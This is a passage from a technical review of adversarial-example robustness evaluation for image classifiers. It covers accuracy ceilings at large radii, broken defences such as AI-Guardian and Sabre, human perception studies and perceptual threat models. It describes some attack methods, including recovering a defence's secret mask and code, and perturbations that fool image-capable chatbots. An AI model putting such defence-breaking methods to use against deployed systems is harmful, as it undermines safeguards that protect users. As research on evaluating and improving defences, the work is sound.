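| Combined with an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

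The biggest gain in the middle of the table came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for perturbations, then testing those perturbations on the real model. Accuracy fell by about a third or more, so CrossMax had made errors harder to find without removing them. Averaging over the random draws also strengthened the attack. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother once they held the randomness fixed.

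They also used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which replaces the model's last layer and retrains it so that every image is known to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then succeed on every image, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan could have run this test before publishing.

The corrected CIFAR-10 accuracy of 10.9% was measured on only 100 images. Zhang and colleagues give it a margin of 2.4 points, but this reflects only the variation between ten repeated runs. With so few images, the accuracy on the full test set could plausibly be between about 6% and 19%. Even 19% is more than 40 points below the AutoAttack score.

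Fort maintained in his note, written before the corrected results, that the defence keeps some real robustness. He said the first attack had targeted a quick demonstration model. His larger model, which combines predictions from all 54 layers of its network, kept a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the limit. He gave no figure for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger models from the original paper because neither the models nor their training code were public, so the larger version may well be more robust than the one they broke. But 20% is less than half of the 48% first reported for CIFAR-100. Fort also argued that some successful attacks had changed what people see in the image, which is a separate objection about the label rather than the strength of the attack.

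The radius should be measured from the original photograph to the final image, however many stages the attack has. An attack may leave the box along the way. The adapted Auto-PGD in the table uses three times the radius for the first 30% of its steps, twice the radius for the next 30% and the correct radius for the rest, because a larger space makes it easier to find a promising direction. Its final images are still within 8/255 of the originals. To avoid repeating the bug, Zhang and colleagues saved their PGD attack's final images to disk and used a separate program to compare them with the originals and run the unmodified defence on them.

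### Ceilings that hold for every model

An attack that can reach 160/255 says nothing about a particular defence, because at that radius no ten-class model can do well. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, every image comes within reach of the same grey square at a radius of 0.5, or 127.5/255, which limits accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%. In general, if $n_c$ of the n test images have label c,

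$$\text{robust accuracy}(0.5)\le\max_c \frac{n_c}{n}$$

This limit applies to every architecture and training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. (If the attacker must use whole colour steps, the argument needs a radius of 128/255.)

At a radius of 1, or 255/255, the box contains every possible image. Unless a classifier gives the same answer for every image, its robust accuracy is then exactly 0, because the attacker can replace each picture with one that gets a different answer.

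An attacker can turn low-contrast images completely grey at smaller radii. If the darkest colour value in an image is a and the brightest is b, an attacker with radius ε can turn the whole image any shade of grey between b − ε and a + ε, provided ε is at least half the range, (b − a)/2. A photograph of a ship in fog with values from 90 to 170 has a range of 80, so the attacker can turn it grey at 40/255. At 50/255 it can become any grey from 120 to 140. At the same radius, an aeroplane against cloud, with values from 100 to 190, can become any grey from 140 to 150. Both images can therefore become the same uniform grey, 140, and the classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

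An attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same image without making either one flat. Suppose their L∞ distance is d, so no colour value differs by more than d. Each colour value in the average of the two images is within d/2 of its value in both originals, so an attacker with a radius of d/2 can reach the average from either one. The classifier gives the average only one label, which must be wrong for at least one of the originals.

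The same reasoning extends to larger groups, because if every two L∞ boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point. If ten images, one from each class, are all within 2ε of each other, an attacker with radius ε can turn them all into the same picture, so at most one of them can count as robust. No two images are more than 1 apart, so at a radius of 0.5 this applies to the whole test set and gives the 10% ceiling again.

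### How far apart are the classes of CIFAR-10?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212 (54/255) between two training images and 0.220 (56/255) between a test image and a training image. The midpoint argument therefore first applies at a radius of 27/255, half the smaller distance. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses the same halved figure, 0.106, and notes that perfect robustness at a given radius requires every pair of images with different labels to be at least twice that radius apart.

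So these images create no conflict at 8/255 or 16/255. At 32/255 at least one pair does conflict, but this hardly limits a model's average accuracy. The model must fail on one image in the closest pair. One failure in a test set of 10,000 images lowers accuracy by 0.01 of a percentage point, and this one may not lower it at all, since both images in the pair are training images. The closest test image is 56 steps from a training image, but the model doesn't have to fail on it at 28/255, because it could be wrong about the training image instead.

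The minimum distance between images with different labels can also depend on a single odd image. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Yang and colleagues found a duplicate image with two different labels, which makes the minimum zero. After they removed three of the 73,257 images, it was 0.094.

To limit average accuracy, one would have to count conflicts among the test images. If the test set contains M pairs of differently labelled images no more than 2ε apart, with no image in more than one pair, each pair costs at least one image, and

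$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\le 1-\frac{M}{n}$$

A hundred such pairs would lower the CIFAR-10 ceiling by one point. Most pairs of photographs are probably much further apart than the minimum, because the L∞ distance is the largest difference in any single colour value. Two pictures are far apart if even one pixel is dark in one and bright in the other.

Yang and colleagues also proved that perfect robustness is geometrically possible when perturbations are smaller than half the minimum distance between images of different classes. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier chooses the class of the nearest image. Moving an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer does not change. But the proof assumes that the classifier already knows every image it will face. It doesn't show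 that training on some of the images can produce a classifier that is robust on the rest. It also doesn't address how the altered images look to people. A high score at 24/255 is therefore geometrically possible, and showing that it is wrong requires other evidence.

### Published scores above the ceiling

Researchers have used the ceiling at 0.5 to identify several faulty published results. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, one of which had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that radius. They took this as a clear sign of gradient masking, and their own attack reduced the accuracy to 5% at a radius of only 0.031, about 8/255.

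Two more cases come from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, presented a defence that places a secret pattern over part of each image, classifies the result and uses a secret code to translate the output back to the true label. They reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, pointed out that their results included attack success rates below 30% at a radius of 2.0. Colour values run only from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1.0 already lets the attacker turn any image into any other. On the MNIST digits, Auto-PGD also succeeded 20% of the time at 0.75 but less than 10% at 1.0, although a larger radius cannot make an attack harder.

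The defence failed once Carlini recovered its secrets. To find the hidden part of the image, he changed one pixel at a time and noted which changes did not affect the output. He then worked out the code and the pattern. At a radius of 0.25, the MNIST radius in the original paper, his attack reduced the official model's accuracy to 0%.

The developers of a defence called Sabre reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.5, as Carlini describes in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024). No classifier can exceed about 10% at that radius, or slightly more because the digits are not equally common. The developers also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack, and explained that the defence improves accuracy by removing noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that leaving the image unchanged would then be a stronger attack than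 the ones they had used.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that a single line of code caused the high score. The evaluation used BPDA where the true gradients would have worked better, and removing BPDA reduced the accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a rounding step that their paper had not described. The attack now needed BPDA but didn't use it, and another one-line change broke the defence again. A one-line change also broke the third version.

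A gradient attack can leave accuracy at 60% at a radius of 0.5 because it may fail to find the grey square. That figure describes only the attack. Adding the grey square to the list of attacks by hand, which requires no gradients, lowers accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10% or less.

### Very large radii as a check on the attack

Mahmood and colleagues ran this kind of check on their ballot networks. They took 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each network classified correctly and ran Auto-PGD at radii up to 255/255, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the margin between the two class scores. Each network predicts both classes, so its true robust accuracy at 255/255 is 0. In the table, "easy" training uses only clearly filled and empty bubbles, and "mixed" training also includes ambiguous marks.

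| Network and training | Cross-entropy: 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 | Margin: 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, easy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | 30.4% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, easy | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, mixed | 82.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | 100% | 0% | 45.3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

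The attack fails the check on all five networks when it uses the cross-entropy loss. It doesn't cause a single error on the first ResNet-20, even though it could replace a filled bubble with a picture of an empty one. Two of the networks become more accurate as the radius grows. Accuracy falls to 0% every time with the margin loss, so the cross-entropy loss caused the failures, not the networks.

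An impossible score at 255/255 does not show how far off the score at 8/255 is. For the ResNet-20 with mixed training, the cross-entropy attack gives 30.4% at 8/255, but the margin attack gives 0%. For the ResNet-20 with easy training, both attacks give 100% at 8/255, which may well be right. A tester who finds an impossible score therefore has to repair the attack and measure again.

An attack that reaches 0% at 255/255 can still overestimate a network's accuracy at small radii. Mahmood and colleagues also attacked a network called Twins, trained on the mixed bubbles. The cross-entropy attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at every radius from 8/255 upwards, but at 4/255 it reduced accuracy only to 24.3%, while the margin attack reduced it to 1.1%. The error was larger for "Ensemble everything everywhere". Attacks with no limit on perturbation size worked so well on it that they drew recognisable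 pictures, but at 8/255 AutoAttack overestimated its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 points.

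## At what radius do people notice the perturbation?

People usually begin to notice an L∞ perturbation between 4/255 and 16/255, depending on the attack, the photograph and whether they can compare it with the original. The point at which they no longer recognise the object is a separate threshold, but papers often merge the two by calling a perturbation "imperceptible" when their test only requires the label to stay correct. Recognition may even fail first, since a viewer who never saw the original might take a skilfully altered photograph of a dog for an ordinary photograph of a cat.

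### Detection experiments

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 pictures of birds. The pictures came from the CUB-200-2011 dataset and were 224×224 pixels. Each set of 50 contained ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People judged one picture at a time as perturbed or not. They almost always missed the smallest perturbations but spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

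These people had seen examples of what to look for, and they saw every bird in several versions, which made comparison easier. Always answering "perturbed" would have been right for four fifths of the pictures, but the low detection rate at 1/255 shows that people didn't do this.

*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studies perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. Twenty-six volunteers compared the original and perturbed versions of high-resolution celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ side by side. For each of 30 pairs per radius, they said which picture was perturbed or that the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

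The 35% may include some real detection, although Xu and colleagues treat it as chance because there were three possible answers. Every pair contained a perturbed picture, so a volunteer who saw no difference and answered "the same" was marked wrong. Chance was therefore probably below a third.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used a harder task, a just-noticeable-difference experiment. People recruited online saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for 250 milliseconds, and another photograph for one second, then said whether the two photographs were the same or different. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. People called the original and the attacked version different 7% of the time at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the rate at 2/255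 is only slightly above the false-alarm rate.

The lowest detection rates come from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which attacks chatbots that accept images. People judged 25 attacked and 25 unaltered pictures, one at a time and in random order. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% of the attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the unaltered ones; at 16/255, the rates were 42% and 2%.

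| Experiment | Pictures | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds, 224×224 | Judge single pictures | over 50% | over 80% | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Faces, high resolution | Pick the altered one of a pair | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | Compare two pictures from memory | 11% | 39% | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs | Judge single pictures | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

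At 8/255, detection rates range from about a quarter to over four fifths. The experiments used different pictures, tasks and attacks, so the table can't show which of these differences matters most. None tested 32/255, but people who notice most perturbations at 16/255 would presumably notice nearly all of them there.

### From large photographs to 32×32 images

None of the four experiments used CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to examine properly without enlargement. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, enlarged them to 256×256 for a pilot study with five people, so each original pixel covered 8×8 pixels. The participants had to name the object, so that study concerns the other threshold. If a CIFAR-10 image and one of the bird photographs appear at the same size on a screen, the speckle on the CIFAR-10 image is seven times coarser. Coarse speckle is generally easier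 to see than very fine speckle, which suggests that people would notice the perturbation at a smaller radius on CIFAR-10.

An enlarged CIFAR-10 image looks blocky or blurred even without a perturbation, so a viewer who can't compare it with the original may not be able to tell a perturbation from poor image quality. Enlarging the image smoothly would also blur the perturbation's speckle. We can infer at most that people would often notice a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the original beside it, and perhaps much less often without it.

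### Equal radii can look different

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at radius 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The table also gives the paper's reported average change per colour value for each attack at this radius, converted to steps of 1/255.

| Attack | Average change per colour value | Share of its pictures selected |
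|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 steps | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 steps | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 9.9 steps | 32% |
| M-Attack | 7.9 steps | 30% |

These rates rank the attacks but don't show how visible each one is. The instructions said that exactly half of the 40 pictures were perturbed, when all of them were, and anyone who selects 20 produces an average of 50% however visible the perturbations are. The ranking still shows that neither the radius nor the average change in colour values explains what people noticed. SSA-CWA changed the colour values more on average than AnyAttack did, but people selected far fewer of its pictures.

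How noticeable a perturbation is depends on its pattern as well as its size. Adding 8 steps to every colour value makes a picture slightly brighter. Adding 8 to half the pixels and subtracting 8 from the other half, in a chessboard pattern, covers the picture with a texture. If no values are clipped at the limits of the colour range, the two changes have the same L∞, L2 and L1 norms.

Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter argued in 2018 that closeness in a norm such as L∞ is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because a change that hardly anyone would notice can be large in the norm. If a photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel changes some colour values by 255 steps. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight shifts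 and rotations as examples of such changes. Closeness isn't sufficient because a change that is small in the norm can be conspicuous, as when it removes a few important edges.

The L∞ box thus leaves out many changes that people would overlook and includes some that they see at once. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) draws the same conclusion about norms and proposes asking people for their judgement during the attack. It reports that the search needs only a few rounds, but the method would still be slow for 10,000 test images.

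### Two measures of visible change

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images one small window at a time. If x and y are the same window in the two images, with means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, then

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The factors with μ compare brightness, and those with σ compare contrast and pattern. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

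SSIM, unlike a norm, depends on the image under the perturbation. Suppose an attack adds or subtracts 8 steps at random. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 4 in its colour values, SSIM falls to about 0.59 with the usual constants. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40, it falls only to 0.98. At 32 steps, the scores are about 0.08 and 0.76. This fits the observation that noise in a photograph is most obvious in smooth areas.

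The other measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), uses a neural network trained to classify images. It passes both images through the network and records the intermediate outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of outputs to length 1, so that only their proportions matter. It then scales each layer according to its size and joins everything into one long list, φ(x). The distance between the images is

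$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Identical images have a distance of 0. The original LPIPS also gives the outputs different weights, learned from people's judgements of which images look alike. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out, so their distances aren't directly comparable with those from the original.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured both quantities on 256×256-pixel crops of photographs and AI-generated images, which they had attacked to fool detectors of AI-generated images.

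| Radius | Average SSIM (1 = identical) | Average LPIPS (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 more than doubles the loss in SSIM, from 0.15 to 0.37, and raises LPIPS from 0.09 to 0.24. The scores also vary between pictures, with standard deviations of 0.12 for SSIM and 0.13 for LPIPS at 16/255. Neither scale has a known point at which a change becomes visible. Eddoubi and colleagues say that a low LPIPS value shows only low measured distortion, and they don't call even their 8/255 perturbations imperceptible. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that such measures, like the norms, cannot handle rotated or shifted images.

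### Is 8/255 too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the standard radius is unrealistically large because even a simple program can detect the attack. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training. They then computed each image's Fourier spectrum, which measures the strength of its fine and coarse patterns, and trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to separate the spectra of clean and attacked images.

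AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the random forest detected every attacked image. The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks also fooled the network every time, and the random forest missed 53% and 43% of their images, which is close to guessing. Detection was easier on larger images, as the random forest missed 11% of AutoAttack's images on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32×32 and 4.3% at 64×64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on CIFAR-10 may not generalise to practical applications. In a 2024 revision, the abstract of *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* adds that human observers can also detect the perturbations.

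The comparison between attacks is weaker evidence against AutoAttack than it appears, because it used undefended networks. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that causes an error, and on an undefended network that change is tiny. AutoAttack's gradient attacks use a fixed radius and often change colour values by the full amount allowed, even when a much smaller change would cause an error. On a robust network, the smallest successful change is larger, so DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner would probably become easier to detect too. Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at smaller radii on ImageNet and CelebA-HQ and still found it easier to detect than the other attacks, but those networks were also undefended.

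The random forest detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 96.3% on CIFAR-10. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, that score implies false alarms on about 8% of the clean ones. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector, which can matter a lot. One of Borji's detectors, which compares a network's internal features with those of normal images, caught all of his altered pictures until he adapted the attack to evade it. The adapted attack was just as successful as the original.

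Robustness can matter even when people see the perturbation. When a program sorts millions of uploaded pictures, usually nobody checks them, so it doesn't matter whether a person would have noticed. Detecting an alteration also doesn't provide the right label. If people still see a horse, a classifier that outputs "ship" is wrong, however obvious the speckle. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to measure model robustness as accurately as possible, which doesn't require the attack to be stealthy. A model that withstands every perturbation up to 8/255 also withstands all the smaller, invisible ones.

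For systems with a human operator, Redgrave and Czajka instead consider small perturbations more dangerous, because the operator has little chance of spotting them, whereas at 8/255 even untrained people can usually see why the model failed. Their argument supports reporting accuracy at small radii as well, but it gives no reason to drop tests at 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites the criticism by Lorenz and colleagues and uses FGSM and PGD for its main results, partly because AutoAttack reduces nearly all non-robust models to below 10% accuracy. But it still calls AutoAttack an important benchmark and reports a comparison with it.

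### A threat model based on perception

Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting attacks by how visible the change is to people, instead of by a norm. Let d*(x, x′) be how different two images look to people, and let ε* be the distance at which they begin to notice a difference, which may vary from image to image. The perceptual threat model allows the attacker any altered image x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*, whether the attack shifts the picture, changes its colours or adds noise. A conspicuous sticker that leaves the class unchanged falls outside this threat model but within the wider unrestricted threat model, which covers every image that the classifier and people assign to different classes.

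Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS in its place. They checked this substitution with a just-noticeable-difference experiment, which collected 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even distances from an untrained network matched people's judgements better than the L2 norm did. However, these correlations compare averages for whole attacks, so they don't show that LPIPS predicts people's judgement of a single pair.

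Attacks with the same LPIPS limit can also differ in how visible their changes are. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for their threat model. One adapts PGD to the LPIPS limit, and the other subtracts a penalty from the loss when the image exceeds the limit. With the limit at 0.5, people called 9% of the first attack's pairs different and 27% of the second's. At a limit of 1, they called 25% and 45% different. Part of the gap may be because one attack stays further inside the limit. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a change they notice in a quarter of pairs is hardly imperceptible.

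The proposal's main weakness is that the learned distance is itself the output of a network. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that such distances inherit networks' sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested this with comparisons of which of two images is closer to a third. Perturbations too small for people to see often changed which image LPIPS and similar measures rated as closer, while people's choice stayed the same. An attacker might therefore find a visible change that LPIPS rates as small, and the threat model might exclude an invisible change that LPIPS rates as large.

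The distance also depends on which network computes it. If the classifier under test computes it, the same limit allows different perturbations for each model. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their main evaluations by always using AlexNet. Attacks are also harder to run under LPIPS, because both the step and the projection need approximations and extra passes through a network. A failed attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness.

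Laidlaw and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network had 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard L∞ radius, but 0.0% under their stronger attack. Their experiment showed people only ImageNet-100 photographs, so it does not establish how visible the attack's changes were on 32×32 images.

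## When does a perturbation change the correct label?

A perturbation changes the correct label when people who see only the altered image would put it in a different class. If a picture of a horse has been altered so that it looks like a dog, the correct answer is "dog", but a robustness test still counts "horse" as a success and "dog" as a failure. On CIFAR-10, this already happens to some images at the standard radius of 8/255. The number of such images in a test depends on the model under attack as well as the radius.

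### Two opposite errors

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) describes two ways a classifier can go wrong near a test image. It is too sensitive if its answer changes while the human label stays the same, which is the usual meaning of "adversarial example". It is too invariant if it keeps its answer when the human label changes. In the table, x is an image with label y that the classifier f gets right, x′ is an altered version of x within the radius, and O(x′) is the human label of x′.

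| Error | Classifier's answer | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive sensitivity | f(x′) ≠ y | O(x′) = y |
| Excessive invariance | f(x′) = y | O(x′) is another class |

Because a standard robustness test takes O(x′) = y for granted, it cannot detect excessive invariance at all.

Whether that assumption holds for an image depends on the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a new label:

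$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\big\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}$$

The symbol ⊥ stands for images that people can't assign to any class. To reach ε*(x), a perturbation must make people see a different class, so making the picture unrecognizable is not enough. The definition doesn't involve a classifier, so ε*(x) depends only on the picture, the norm and human vision.

### Why one radius cannot suit every image

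Suppose a carefully chosen perturbation of 20/255 makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog. Brightening the whole photograph by 40/255 still leaves it a horse. L∞ distance doesn't match human perception here, because the smaller perturbation is the one that changes the correct label.

Training a model to be robust at a radius of 16/255 gives no protection against an error on the brightened horse. Training at 40/255 requires the model to classify every image in the box as a horse, including the one that looks like a dog. Between 20/255 and 40/255, both problems occur, so no radius rules out both errors.

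In principle, a radius that is too large is a more serious problem than one that is too small. A small radius may leave the model excessively sensitive, but other measures, such as training on brightened photographs, might fix that. A model that is robust beyond ε*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of image x, is certain to make an error of excessive invariance on that image. ε*(x) also varies between images, so a radius that is safe for a large, high-contrast truck may be too large for a small bird against a pale sky.

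The disagreement is also easy to produce with other norms and larger photographs. Tramèr and colleagues painted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, which changed the image by an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any L2 limit that allows one allows the other. For the L∞ norm, they cite a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Both are ImageNet classes, and random noise of that size has no such effect.

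### A perfect distance would already be a perfect classifier

It is hard to avoid the conflict by replacing the norm with a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

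To prove this, suppose we have an aligned distance for CIFAR-10. We can pick one example of each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest example. For a picture of a frog, say, alignment guarantees that the frog example is nearer than the other nine, so the label is always correct. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't.

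The lemma is less discouraging than it sounds, because a robustness test needs far less than alignment. Alignment requires every frog to be closer to every other frog, in any pose and colour, than to any other animal, while a test only needs a limit around each photograph within which the label stays the same. Learned distances such as LPIPS can't be perfect, but they may be close enough to be useful. The 0-or-1 distance in the proof would make a poor limit, since any radius below 1 would let the attacker swap a horse for any other horse.

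### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to test whether real models make errors of excessive invariance. Such errors come from too much robustness, so the test needed highly robust models, and MNIST was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. Digits are also simple enough for a program to find label-changing perturbations by comparing pixels. The researchers expected the same trade-off to appear in other tasks once stronger models existed.

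Their program searched the training set for a digit that looked similar to a test digit but belonged to a different class. It could shift, shear and resize the training digit, and rotate it by up to 20 degrees. It then moved the test digit's pixels towards that image as far as the radius allowed. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Neither method used a classifier. At a radius of 0.4, either method can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten black background from 0 to 0.4.

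Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

| Radius | Relabelled, automated | Relabelled, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the raters gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% of raters agreed on each of the other two.

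One network provably gives the original label for 87% of test digits under every perturbation up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples (Tramèr and colleagues give 63% in their detailed results) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, and the disagreement follows from the robustness it guarantees. The network kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automated examples, but people chose a different label for 37 of the 100, so the network and the people could agree on only about 60.

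Other networks show the same pattern. The next table compares the usual robust accuracy, which uses the original labels, with how often each network agrees with the labels people gave the automated examples. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences that Lukas Schott's group designed for MNIST.

| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
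|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

At 0.3, the two networks with high robust accuracy never assigned the new label, while the undefended one did so a third of the time. These results come from small sets of images, because most automated attempts failed to change the label, but a separate comparison supports them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that the networks' labels matched people's less often as the training radius grew. Even networks trained at small radii matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

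### How a model can ignore the change and still score well

A network can be insensitive to changes that turn one digit into another and still classify ordinary digits almost perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to gaps in MNIST, whose digits are centred and cleanly written and don't include the awkward in-between shapes that people can still read. A network trained on MNIST can therefore rely on a feature that is very stable and happens to predict the class in this dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

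In one artificial task, the true label is the sign of a feature $x_1$, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, $x_2$, is +1 or −1. It is only weakly related to the label in general but almost always agrees with it in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ has nearly 100% robust accuracy by the original labels on this dataset, even against an attacker with a radius of 0.99, who can never flip the sign of $x_2$. But the same attacker can always flip the sign of $x_1$, which changes the true label without changing the classifier's output, so the classifier's agreement with the true label under attack is 0%.

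A natural remedy is to vary the unimportant features during training. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before perturbing them. This made it harder for networks to become robust at large radii, and the networks agreed with people's labels more often. Those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network.

All of these experiments used digits. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people and perturbations of 32/255 moved images from one class towards another. They suggest that models trained to withstand 32/255 may already be too invariant, but they did not measure this. They also left open whether labels change at 8/255.

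### Where robust accuracy at 8/255 might level off

Bartoldson and colleagues reached that question by asking how much better CIFAR-10 models could get at the standard radius. Their best network, with 73.71% robust accuracy, has 366 million parameters. They trained it on 500 million image samples, nearly all of them synthetic, drawn from 300 million different pictures that image generators had produced. To find out how far this approach could go, they trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the formula is

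$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and L is the loss under attack. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last one never does.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, that converts the loss L to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. A network with 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect training images should have a loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 74%. Making both numbers ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times as much computation, raises the predicted accuracy to 81%. With an infinite network and infinite data, the predicted loss is 0.48 and the predicted accuracy is about 90%.

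This plateau is extrapolated far beyond any existing network, and it depends on the assumptions. A second formula, fitted to more of the data, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the plateau at about 87%. The first formula levels off at about 84% when the synthetic images match the quality of those from one of the better generators in the study. Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network. They estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use.

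### What people saw in the images that fooled the network

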